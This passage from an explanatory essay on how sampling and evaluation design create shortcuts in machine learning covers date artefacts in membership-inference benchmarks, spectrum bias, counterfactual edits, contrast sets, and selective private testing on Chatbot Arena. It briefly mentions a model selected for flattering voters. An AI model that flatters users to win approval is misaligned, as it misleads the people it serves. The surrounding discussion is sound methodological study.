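Some of the traces are very small. Meeus and colleagues, who created the Gutenberg benchmark, restricted both groups to books published between 1850 and 1910. But the website had changed the text it adds to the front of each book, including a link whose ending went from ".htm" to ".html". Even without this added text, a blind method identified 16.6% of the members at the 1% level. In the translated captions, the clue was the absence of occasional Russian letters, which the translation program had removed from the non-members.

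Das and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks provide no evidence about whether a model reveals its training data. However, a blind method's success does not prove that an attack relied on the same traces, and several of the margins are tiny. The word-based classifiers also learned from labelled members and non-members, which some attacks do not need. On BookMIA, the blind classifier's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.80, below the attack's 0.88, when no author appeared in both its training and test data. The conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because a high score on a benchmark where a blind method does this well could come from either a good attack or a good guess about dates.

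Other experiments provide more direct evidence that attacks benefit from dates. Duan and colleagues, who built the two "Temporal" benchmarks to test this suspicion, found that attacks became more successful as the time gap between members and non-members grew. Meeus and colleagues narrowed the gap in their own benchmark to a single month, and their best attack found 2.5% of the members, compared with 5.9% for an earlier attack on the wider gap. Even a one-month gap left differences in the text, since papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely to contain the name "GPT-4" or a formatting term from a major conference whose deadline fell that month.

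As a remedy, Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models whose developers split the data at random before training. Models trained on the Pile, a public text collection with an official test set, are one example. If the developers filtered the training data after the split, researchers must apply the same filter to the non-members. However, these are not the commercial models whose training data people most want to investigate.

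### Very sick cases and very healthy controls

Cases and controls can also come from opposite ends of a range of severity. A researcher evaluating a new blood test for cancer might take samples from patients on a cancer ward and from healthy volunteers. In practice, doctors would use the test on people with vague symptoms, some of whom have early cancer and many of whom have something else. Medical researchers call the resulting error in the test's estimated accuracy *spectrum bias*, which Ransohoff and Feinstein described in 1978.

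Suppose the test is positive in 90% of advanced cancers, 40% of early cancers, 30% of people with a benign disease of the same organ and 2% of healthy people. The study on the ward would report that the test detects 90% of cancers with a false positive rate of 2%. At a clinic where 30% of the cancers are advanced and 60% of the people without cancer have the benign disease, the test would detect 55% of cancers with a false positive rate of 19%. The odds ratio would be 441 in the study and about 5 in the clinic. A model trained on the study's patients would learn the larger odds ratio and rely far too heavily on the test when used at the clinic.

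Lijmer and colleagues (1999) looked for this effect in published evaluations of diagnostic tests. Studies that compared patients known to have a disease with a separate control group reported odds ratios about three times as high, on average, as studies of a single clinical population.

Spectrum bias can occur even when equipment and record-keeping are the same for cases and controls. The test responds to the disease, or at least to its late stages, so an expert who inspected the model would find nothing strange about the predictor, even though the model gives it the wrong weight.

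### Drawing both groups from one cohort

The most direct solution is to define the population first and choose cases and controls from it afterwards. *Pivotal evaluation of the accuracy of a biomarker used for classification* (2008) sets out a version for medical tests, known as the PRoBE design, for "prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation". It has four main steps:

1. Researchers decide who would take the test in practice and enrol a cohort of such people.
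2. They collect and store everyone's samples in the same way, before anyone knows who has or will develop the disease.
3. Once the outcomes are known, they pick cases and controls at random from the cohort.
4. The laboratory analyses the stored samples without knowing which are which.

Collecting the samples before the outcome keeps differences in handling from separating the groups. Random selection prevents researchers from choosing unusually ill cases or unusually healthy controls. The laboratory still analyses only a fraction of the controls, so the design keeps the main saving of a case-control study. The remaining distortion is a constant shift from over-representing cases, which a corrected intercept removes.

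Assembling the cohort is difficult because, at the invented population's base rate of 0.42%, researchers would have to enrol about 24,000 people to obtain 100 cases. Researchers could not do this for COVID-19 in early 2020. People who volunteer for research may also differ from the patients who would eventually take the test.

PRoBE does not remove predictors that work only within the cohort. Suppose the cohort includes a cancer centre and a general hospital with different scanners. People at the cancer centre are more likely to have cancer, so the scanner predicts cancer even in a random sample of the cohort. A model could rely on the scanner and fail at a third hospital. PRoBE also does not remove proxies for a doctor's suspicion. For example, a network trained on hip X-rays can rely on hospital routines that are associated with fractures.

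### Baselines without the relevant information

Das and colleagues' blind methods are an example of a check that works on almost any dataset, including existing ones. Researchers train a classifier on data that leaves out the information that should matter, such as X-rays with the lungs blacked out, or patients' ages without their voice recordings. If this *blind baseline* separates the classes, the sample contains other cues that a full model could exploit. Language researchers apply the same idea with classifiers trained on only part of each example.

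*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more specialised version for chest X-rays. Its "detectives" are networks that each test for one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. They could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a popular public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This suggests that sharpness and contrast are not shortcuts in those three collections, but testing for shoulder position would require another network.

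A blind baseline that fails to separate the classes may be too weak. The researchers who built LAION-MI trained a classifier on the captions and kept a subset in which it could hardly distinguish members from non-members on average. Das and colleagues still found their rare characters, because a trace that occurs in less than 1% of examples barely affects an average but can identify those examples with near certainty.

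Blind baselines also miss spectrum bias, because they exclude the information that would reveal it. If the positive X-rays all show severe pneumonia, a classifier trained on the images with the lungs removed may not reveal the problem.

A blind baseline may do well because it uses a legitimate predictor, such as age, which predicts many diseases in the wider population. Comparing the baseline's AUC in the sample with its AUC in the population where the model will be used would help to show whether this is the case. Even if a blind baseline can use a trace, the full model may not. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the trace and measure the model's response, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the letters on the X-rays.

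## Contrast pairs and deliberately hard examples

Language researchers found a blind baseline that worked in *natural language inference*. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For two widely used datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, paid online workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

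In natural language inference, the label describes a relation between two sentences, so it should be hard to predict from one sentence alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

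The workers had apparently taken shortcuts. To contradict a premise, they often added "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write an entailed sentence, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or deleted words, so entailed hypotheses were short. Neutral hypotheses were longer because workers added a reason or purpose. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their sample premise about two running dogs came with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors".

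Researchers call these traces of the writing process *annotation artefacts*, a kind of shortcut. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found them in three datasets written by language models instead of people. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models may produce similar artefacts.

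### Balancing everything except the edit

One remedy is to have people edit existing examples until the label changes. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked online workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. Training on both versions is called *counterfactual data augmentation*. Any word that survives the edit appears once with each label, so only the edited words can separate the classes.

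The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on original and edited test reviews.

| Training reviews | Original test reviews | Edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Their 1,707 edited versions | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% |

The classifier trained on originals does so badly on edited reviews because the edits reverse the associations of the words left unchanged. It had learned, for example, that "horror" goes with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. When a worker turns a negative horror review into a positive one, "horror" stays in the text, and the classifier still counts it as evidence of a negative review. Training on both versions cancels both associations. BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, was less affected, scoring 87.4% on originals and 82.2%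 on edited reviews before it was trained on any pairs.

On Amazon, Twitter and Yelp data, training on pairs also beat training on the same number of originals in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of model. On the original film site, however, the pairs lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and the linear classifier's by 1.4. If horror films get worse reviews on that site, genre is a legitimate predictor there, and balancing the data to remove it lowers accuracy in the same way as matching patients by age.

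For sentence pairs, workers also rewrote the premise and kept the hypothesis, so that the same hypothesis appeared with all three labels. A classifier trained on only the hypotheses from this data reached 44% accuracy on SNLI, compared with 60% when trained on an equally small set of ordinary SNLI examples. It reached 69% when trained on the full dataset, but the rest of the gap comes from having more data, so the fall from 60% to 44% is the fair measure of the benefit.

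### A valid predictor that nobody edits

Balancing removes every association in the unedited text, whether or not it would hold when the model is used. Suppose half of 1,000 film reviews are positive. Each contains either "gripping" or "dull" and mentions whether the reviewer stayed to the end or left early. The adjective indicates the correct label in 80% of the reviews, because the other 20% negate it, as in "hardly gripping". Whether the reviewer stayed also indicates the correct label in 80% of the reviews, independently of the adjective. The model's only inputs are which adjective occurs and whether the reviewer stayed.

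An editor now flips each review's label by swapping only the adjective. This also works for the negated reviews, since "hardly dull" is praise.

| Review | Originals (positive / negative) | Odds of positive | Originals and edits (positive / negative) | Odds of positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping, stayed | 320 / 20 | 16 | 400 / 100 | 4 |
| Gripping, left | 80 / 80 | 1 | 400 / 100 | 4 |
| Dull, stayed | 80 / 80 | 1 | 100 / 400 | 0.25 |
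| Dull, left | 20 / 320 | 0.06 | 100 / 400 | 0.25 |

In the originals, each predictor multiplies the odds by 16 with the other held fixed. After editing, the adjective still multiplies the odds by 16, but staying to the end no longer changes them. Training on the data after editing, instead of on the originals, lowers the model's AUC on ordinary reviews from 0.90 to 0.80. On reviews that contain neither adjective, the model trained on the originals could still reach 0.80 from the remark about leaving, while the other model could do no better than chance.

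A shortcut such as "horror" would stop being predictive in this sample for the same reason, so the paired data don't distinguish it from the remark about leaving. A simple offset can't restore the lost predictor, as it can for age in a matched medical sample, because nobody can count how often every possible phrase occurs in the population. Developers can instead dilute the pairs with unedited reviews. If the training data contain 10,000 original reviews and edited versions of only 1,000 of them, the odds ratio for staying falls only from 16 to 8.6, but any shortcut that was equally strong remains just as predictive.

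### Theory and tests of incomplete edits

Joshi and He (2021) prove a similar result for linear models in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In their setup, each predictor follows a bell curve whose average is on one side of zero for positive examples and on the other for negative ones. Some predictors are valid and the rest are shortcuts. If editors move every valid predictor to the opposite class's average, the trained model ignores the shortcuts. If they move only some, the model cannot distinguish the unedited ones from shortcuts and ignores them too.

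Incomplete editing can therefore be worse than none. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the ideal model's output, on data where the shortcuts no longer predict anything. Let *a* be the share of the valid predictors' squared signal that lies in the edited ones. With shortcuts as strong as the valid predictors, their proposition states that incomplete editing increases the error whenever *a* is below about 0.767. A direct calculation from the same assumptions gives

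error with incomplete edits = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

error with no edits = 1/6

which puts the break-even point at one half. The exact threshold is therefore doubtful, but by either figure, editors who miss most of the valid signal do harm.

To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the edited SNLI pairs by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa, a more extensively trained successor to BERT, on 700 examples and their 700 edited versions, using one type of edit at a time. The table compares training on pairs made by inserting words with training on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples.

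| Type of edit in the test set | Trained on ordinary examples | Trained on insertion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Deleted words | 65.8% | 69.8% |
| Replaced words | 75.2% | 67.8% |
| Replaced phrases | 76.8% | 70.5% |
| Changed quantities | 74.4% | 66.3% |
| Changed negation | 69.3% | 55.0% |

Training on insertions improved performance on insertions and on deletions, which are insertions in reverse, but hurt it on all other types of edit, most of all negation. Training on pairs with replaced phrases transferred better, probably because that category is broad enough to include many other edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, most types of pairs did little harm and often helped. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples for BoolQ came from the paired data, so the ordinary examples could keep the other predictors useful.

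Real edited datasets mix several types of edit, and including more types improved accuracy on MultiNLI when the number of examples was held fixed. But RoBERTa scored only 70.0% on MultiNLI after training on the full set of SNLI pairs, compared with 73.8% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. The older BERT scored about the same with either, at 60.2% and 59.7%. The pairs helped only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. Adding ordinary examples brings in more kinds of valid predictor, which adding edited examples may not do if they repeat the same few edits.

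The editors also introduced new shortcuts. Inserting "not" is a quick way to create a contradiction, and negation words predicted contradiction even more strongly in the edited data than in SNLI. On MultiNLI examples that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

*Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) found, using simulated data, that counterexamples to a weak predictor improved results on similar examples, but models still failed on examples that contained only the stronger predictor. So a model that stops relying on one predictor may not switch to a better one. Looser edits may help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely, and in some settings these rewrites worked better as training data than people's minimal edits.

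### Contrast sets as tests

Edited examples have different drawbacks when they are used only for testing, because they don't change the model's weights. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts, often a dataset's creators, make small edits to test examples, usually so that the right answer changed. An original example and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. Models scored lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests for all ten datasets studied. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and a model for questions that need arithmetic fell from 79.9 to 54.2 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer.

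The edits could have made the examples harder for everyone, so Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four datasets. Their accuracy on film reviews barely changed, from 94.3% before the edits to 93.9% after. On one reading-comprehension dataset, however, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so some of the model's drop there reflects harder examples.

They also report *consistency*, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every version right. This is usually much lower than accuracy, which can make a model look worse than it is. On film reviews, BERT classified 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edited versions correctly. Independent errors would give a consistency of 79%, and BERT's was 78%. A grammar parser had to decide whether a phrase belonged to a verb, as in "demanded talks with great urgency", or to a noun, as in "demanded talks with local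 US commanders". Independent errors would give a consistency of about 30%, but the parser's was 17%. It seems to have often given the same answer to both versions, whatever the phrase contained.

A low score on a contrast set can show that a model relies on such a shortcut, but a high score cannot rule out others, because nobody can write every relevant edit. Neither score estimates accuracy in use, because balancing the sets makes some legitimate context uninformative. Gardner and colleagues did not train their models on similar sets, and doing so could have taught the models new shortcuts.

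### Choosing examples that a model gets wrong

Another way to make a dataset harder is to keep only the examples that an existing model misclassifies. If the model used a shortcut, the remaining examples should be those where the shortcut fails. But this selection depends on both the predictors and the outcome, and it can reverse a predictor's relationship with the outcome instead of removing it.

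In the invented film reviews, a model that used only the adjective would misclassify 200 of the 1,000 originals. Among those 200, every review with "gripping" is negative and every review with "dull" is positive. A new model trained only on them would learn the reverse of the correct rule, even though the adjective is a valid predictor across all 1,000.

Gururangan and colleagues anticipated this problem when they considered deleting the SNLI examples that their one-sentence classifier got right. Without the contradictions that contain "no", the word would mostly appear in neutral and entailed sentences and become a new artefact. Deleting easy examples would also remove useful evidence, such as examples showing that a dog is an animal. They used the examples the classifier got wrong as a hard test set. The best of three models scored 72.7% on it, compared with 93.4% on the easy examples.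 The gap is evidence that the models relied on artefacts, but its size partly reflects the selection, because the hard set contains the examples where the artefacts point to the wrong label.

Reweighting examples is a gentler alternative to deleting them. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to examples that a one-sentence model already classifies easily. Accuracy on SNLI was 0.2 points higher with reweighting than without it, so accuracy did not fall on ordinary test data, even though the artefacts are still useful there.

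In *adversarial data collection*, people try to write new examples that a model gets wrong, and the model answers them as they write. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages either normally or with a bonus for each question that fooled a model. They then trained RoBERTa on 11,300 questions of one kind or the other. The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the correct answer.

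| Test questions | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on a random sample of adversarial questions | Trained only on questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Written to fool BERT | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| DROP (arithmetic) | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 41.3 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| NewsQA (news) | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| SearchQA (web search) | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |

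Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions, including those in DROP, which was also built by using a model to select hard questions, but it worsened results on most other tests. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions instead. The last two columns of the table separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that fooled it. On the three ordinary test sets in the table, keeping only those questions lowered results further.

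The mix of questions may explain why. One set of ordinary questions included 148 that began with "when", but the corresponding set of questions that fooled BERT had only 50. Workers probably noticed that BERT was good at dates and stopped asking about them. They asked more questions that needed arithmetic, where BERT was weak. The sample therefore reflected one model's weaknesses, and a model trained on it was trained on fewer of the questions that people ordinarily ask. Adding the original 23,100 training questions reduced the damage but did not always remove it.

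### Vulnerable code and its patches

When programmers fix a security flaw, the software project's history keeps both the flawed and the repaired version, which form a ready-made contrast pair. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) used this history to build PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable functions (short units of a program) and 228,800 harmless ones. In a subset of 5,480 pairs, a vulnerable function and its patched version share at least 80% of their text.

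The paper's best-known result comes from PrimeVul's full test set, not its pairs. StarCoder2, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters, was trained on an older dataset called BigVul and had an F1 of 68 on that dataset but 3 on PrimeVul. F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, and is given here on a scale of 0 to 100. Shortcuts may account for part of this fall, but the datasets differ in other ways. Only about a quarter of BigVul's vulnerable labels were correct, and 12.7% of its vulnerable test functions also appeared in its training data. PrimeVul has a lower base rate, which reduces precision and therefore F1. After training on PrimeVul itself, StarCoder2 reached 18.

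Ding and colleagues counted how often a model classified both versions in a pair correctly. The table shows this and the other possible outcomes as percentages of the 564 test pairs. GPT-4 was told to reason step by step. The figures for GPT-4 and for guessing come from the same test.

| Model | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called harmless | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | 2.3 | 8.2 | 88.3 | 1.2 |
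| GPT-4 | 12.9 | 54.3 | 24.5 | 8.3 |
| Random guessing | 22.7 | 26.2 | 26.4 | 24.7 |

GPT-4 probably told the two versions apart better than chance, but only weakly. When it gave them different answers, it had them the right way round in 73 pairs and the wrong way round in 47. Ding and colleagues conclude that it did no better than guessing. That is true of the first column, but guessing gives the two versions different answers about half the time, while a model usually gives the same answer to two nearly identical texts.

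Only about 3% of the functions in StarCoder2's training data were vulnerable, so a model unsure about both versions will call both harmless. Checking which version received the higher risk score would avoid this problem, but changing the threshold for calling a function vulnerable would probably not be enough. When the researchers gave vulnerable functions more weight in training a smaller model, the main effect was that it called both versions vulnerable more often.

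The low scores are consistent with reliance on shortcuts, such as a project's coding style, which the two versions share. They could also arise because the function alone does not contain the answer. A function's safety can depend on whether another part of the program has already checked its input, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that judging the function alone may be "an impossible question". The paired test is also harder than scanning a whole project, where most harmless functions look nothing like the vulnerable ones. It is closer to checking whether a patch has worked. That ability matters too, because a scanner that still flags repaired code is of limited use, but it is different from finding flaws in ordinary code.

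StarCoder2 and GPT-4 are now old models, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers still use the pairs. *Learning to Focus* (2025) uses the lines that changed between the vulnerable and patched versions to train a component that finds the relevant parts of a function, and leaves the main validation and test data unchanged. The model can therefore learn from the programmers' edits while other features of the code remain available as predictors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses 187 pairs from 60 projects to study how language models that audit code respond to evidence from other analysis software. Its rationale is that a model that reasons about the code should flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one. This holds only if the model has enough information to tell the versions apart.

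## How an evaluation sample decides which model survives

Evaluating models on a contrast set or a matched sample can affect what the released model relies on, even though scoring a model doesn't change its weights. Developers use the scores to choose between trained models, to tune settings such as the length of training, and to decide what data the next model should learn from.

### Choosing between trained models

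Suppose a developer has four models of the invented population. One was trained on the age-matched sample, so it treats old age as slightly protective. Another was trained on the full population, and the other two each use a single predictor. The developer can test them on an age-matched sample with five controls per case, or on the whole population.

| Model | AUC on the matched sample | AUC in the population |
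|---|---|---|
| Trained on the matched sample | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Symptom only | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Trained on the full population | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Age only | 0.50 | 0.78 |

A developer who picks the model with the highest score on the matched sample releases the worst of the four. The full-population model scores badly on that sample because it relies on age. It ranks old people without the symptom above young people with it, which is right in the population but wrong in the matched sample. Even a developer who trained every candidate on full-population data could release a model that ignores age by testing on a matched benchmark.

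The weights that undo matching in training can also correct the evaluation. If each control is weighted when computing the AUC, the matched sample gives the population AUCs. These weights aren't needed when the test sample's controls were dropped at random.

### Models that tie on held-out data

The candidates' scores are often almost equal. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. A developer choosing among these models faces the Rashomon effect. The held-out score can't show which model relies on the right predictors, so the choice depends on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights.

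Suppose the invented records also show who draws a state pension. In the developer's country, all old people and no young people do. A model with a coefficient of 2.30 for age and 0 for the pension then makes the same predictions as a model with these coefficients swapped, so no test on data from that country can distinguish them. In a second country, half of old people draw no pension, regardless of their health. Test data from there would favor the age model, whose AUC would still be 0.82, over the pension model, whose AUC would fall to 0.73.

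Genetic variants often come in near-duplicate groups like this. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predicted pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of one variant per group. The models did about equally well on British test participants but varied much more on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so the British results were little help in predicting which model would transfer.

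Neural networks can differ in this way even with identical inputs. The researchers trained five copies of BERT from different random starting points and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. To measure reliance on gender, the researchers compared a sentence about a person in a given profession, such as a doctor walking, with the same sentence about a woman and about a man. The difference between the two similarity scores should be zero for a model that ignores gender. The correlation between these differences and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models and 0.3 in others. More accurate models were only slightly more likely to follow the stereotype, so a developer could have avoided the models that relied most on gender with little loss of accuracy,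 but only by testing for that reliance.

Choosing a model by its score on one extra test, though, leaves its use of most other shortcuts to chance. When the researchers fine-tuned the same five copies on MultiNLI, all 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on its matched test set. They then ran the models on tests designed to defeat particular shortcuts. Ordinary accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with scores on a test with spelling errors, and 0.07 with scores on one where sentences share words without one implying the other. Scores on the special tests also correlated weakly with each other.

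D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, where models that rely on different predictors score equally well on held-out data, from cases where the shortcut improves the held-out score. In the clinic example, a model that uses the printed mark on the records scores higher, so selection favours it.

### Tuning settings and deciding when to stop

A single training method can yield hundreds of candidate models, because it has many possible settings and stopping points. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice between candidates matters on four datasets with a known shortcut. One of these, CelebA, is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair. About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut, which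 makes it more likely to misclassify blond men.

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately, where a group is a combination of attributes such as "blond and male". Calculating it requires group labels. The researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings for each of seven training methods on each dataset. They chose the settings and the stopping point by either worst-group accuracy or average accuracy on the validation data. The table shows the chosen models' worst-group accuracy on test data for five of the methods, averaged over the four datasets. The last column is calculated by subtracting the drops that the paper reports.

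| Training method | Needs group labels for training | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Showing each class equally often | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Showing each group equally often | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Discarding examples until groups are equal | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Giving most weight to the worst group | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

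Across all seven methods, results were between 10.4 and 24.4 percentage points lower when models were chosen by average accuracy. Ordinary training with a well-chosen stopping point and settings beat every special method whose settings were chosen by average accuracy. A developer who can label groups in only one part of the data should therefore label the validation set. The researchers also concluded that group labels matter most for model selection.

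Both selection methods used the same validation examples, so the difference comes entirely from how much each example counted. Average accuracy weights each group by its size. By the paper's counts, CelebA has 1,387 blond men among 162,770 photographs. With that mix, a model that misclassified all of them would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

Stopping time matters because several of the methods reached their best worst-group accuracy early and then declined. Showing rare groups more often increases their influence on a network only while it still gets them wrong. Once the network has memorised the few rare training examples, repeating them has little effect. Without early stopping and strong penalties on large weights, the method that showed each group equally often lost 12 points of worst-group accuracy. The method that discarded examples until the groups were equal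 lost only 1.5, because the remaining data is balanced even if the network memorises it.

Group labels are expensive, and often nobody knows the shortcut in advance. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) replaces these labels with the predictions of a deliberately biased classifier. The method divides the validation examples into cells by true label and biased prediction, then averages the accuracy across cells. With two classes there are four cells. A model that copies the biased classifier gets two cells entirely right and two wrong, so it scores 50%, as does a model that always predicts the opposite. A model that is right 80% of the time in every cell scores 80%. This method avoids the reversal that can occur when a test contains only the examples a biased model gets wrong, but it depends on the biased classifier using the shortcut that matters.

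### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known evaluation sample for language models is a stream of votes from the public. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, opened in 2023. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models that the site has picked, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site turns the votes into a ranking with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a strength and assumes

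P(A beats B) = e^(strength of A) / (e^(strength of A) + e^(strength of B))

This is a logistic regression in which the predictors are the names of the two models. The site rescales the strengths so that a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds in favor of the higher-rated model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the top model won 58% of its comparisons with the model in 20th place. That is a gap of only about 56 points, so small changes in score can move a model several places.

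In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million comparisons involving 243 models and found that companies could test unreleased versions privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. The paper's conference abstract reports that one of the 27 went public in second place, though it does not name the company. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which had submitted its own models and suspected that the site was showing them too rarely.

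Picking the highest of several scores rewards luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the copies did not really differ. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score still gains from the error. With margins of about 20 points either way, as in this test, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

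The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulations, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also maintains that any company may test privately. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

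Hays and colleagues studied a related tactic, in which a company publicly enters several near-copies of a model. They proved that this can improve the company's best rank even if every voter behaves as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, because each copy gets its own random set of votes. As a remedy, they propose that companies rank their own models. If the votes contradict a company's ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores, so a copy that scores well by chance gains almost nothing.

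New votes and better rules can remove luck from private testing, but if 27 versions really differ, testing them still selects the one that voters prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on which properties of an answer win votes.

### Length and style as predictors of votes

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran the site, reported that the ranking changed after a correction for the length and formatting of answers. The correction treats style as an additional predictor:

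log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Here "style" could be the number of words or headings, and γ measures how much it sways voters. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and loading time in its Bradley–Terry model. The Arena team extended its correction to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, after noticing that newer models had become more expressive.

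Correcting for length can discard real differences in quality, much as matching on age discards a real predictor of disease. Longer answers may win partly because they contain more information, and *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2025) found this when language models were the judges. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

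Automated judges seem to be swayed more by length than Arena's voters are. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model compares answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated what this judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long, which raised the benchmark's correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. If people had favoured length as strongly as the judge did, the correction should have lowered the correlation.

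How people vote also matters. In *SocialArena* (2026), which tests role-playing, annotators followed detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, and the longer answer won only 51% of the time. However, the answers were short, so length had less chance to affect those choices. A company that selects models by quick, unexplained votes is more likely to select for presentation, or for flattery, as in the GPT-4o episode discussed later.

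### Training on data that resembles the test

An evaluation sample can also change a model's weights indirectly, by giving developers a reason to collect training data that resembles it. Arena supplies such data, because a company that hosts its own model for the site receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%, close to the 38.6% that the last two groups received in Singh and colleagues' estimate, and said it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use.

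Old prompts are useful preparation because some of them recur. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

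| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on the multiple-choice knowledge test stayed about the same or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. But a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of how well a model converses, so the gain could also include improvements that users would notice elsewhere. A test on real conversations from another source would have been more informative.

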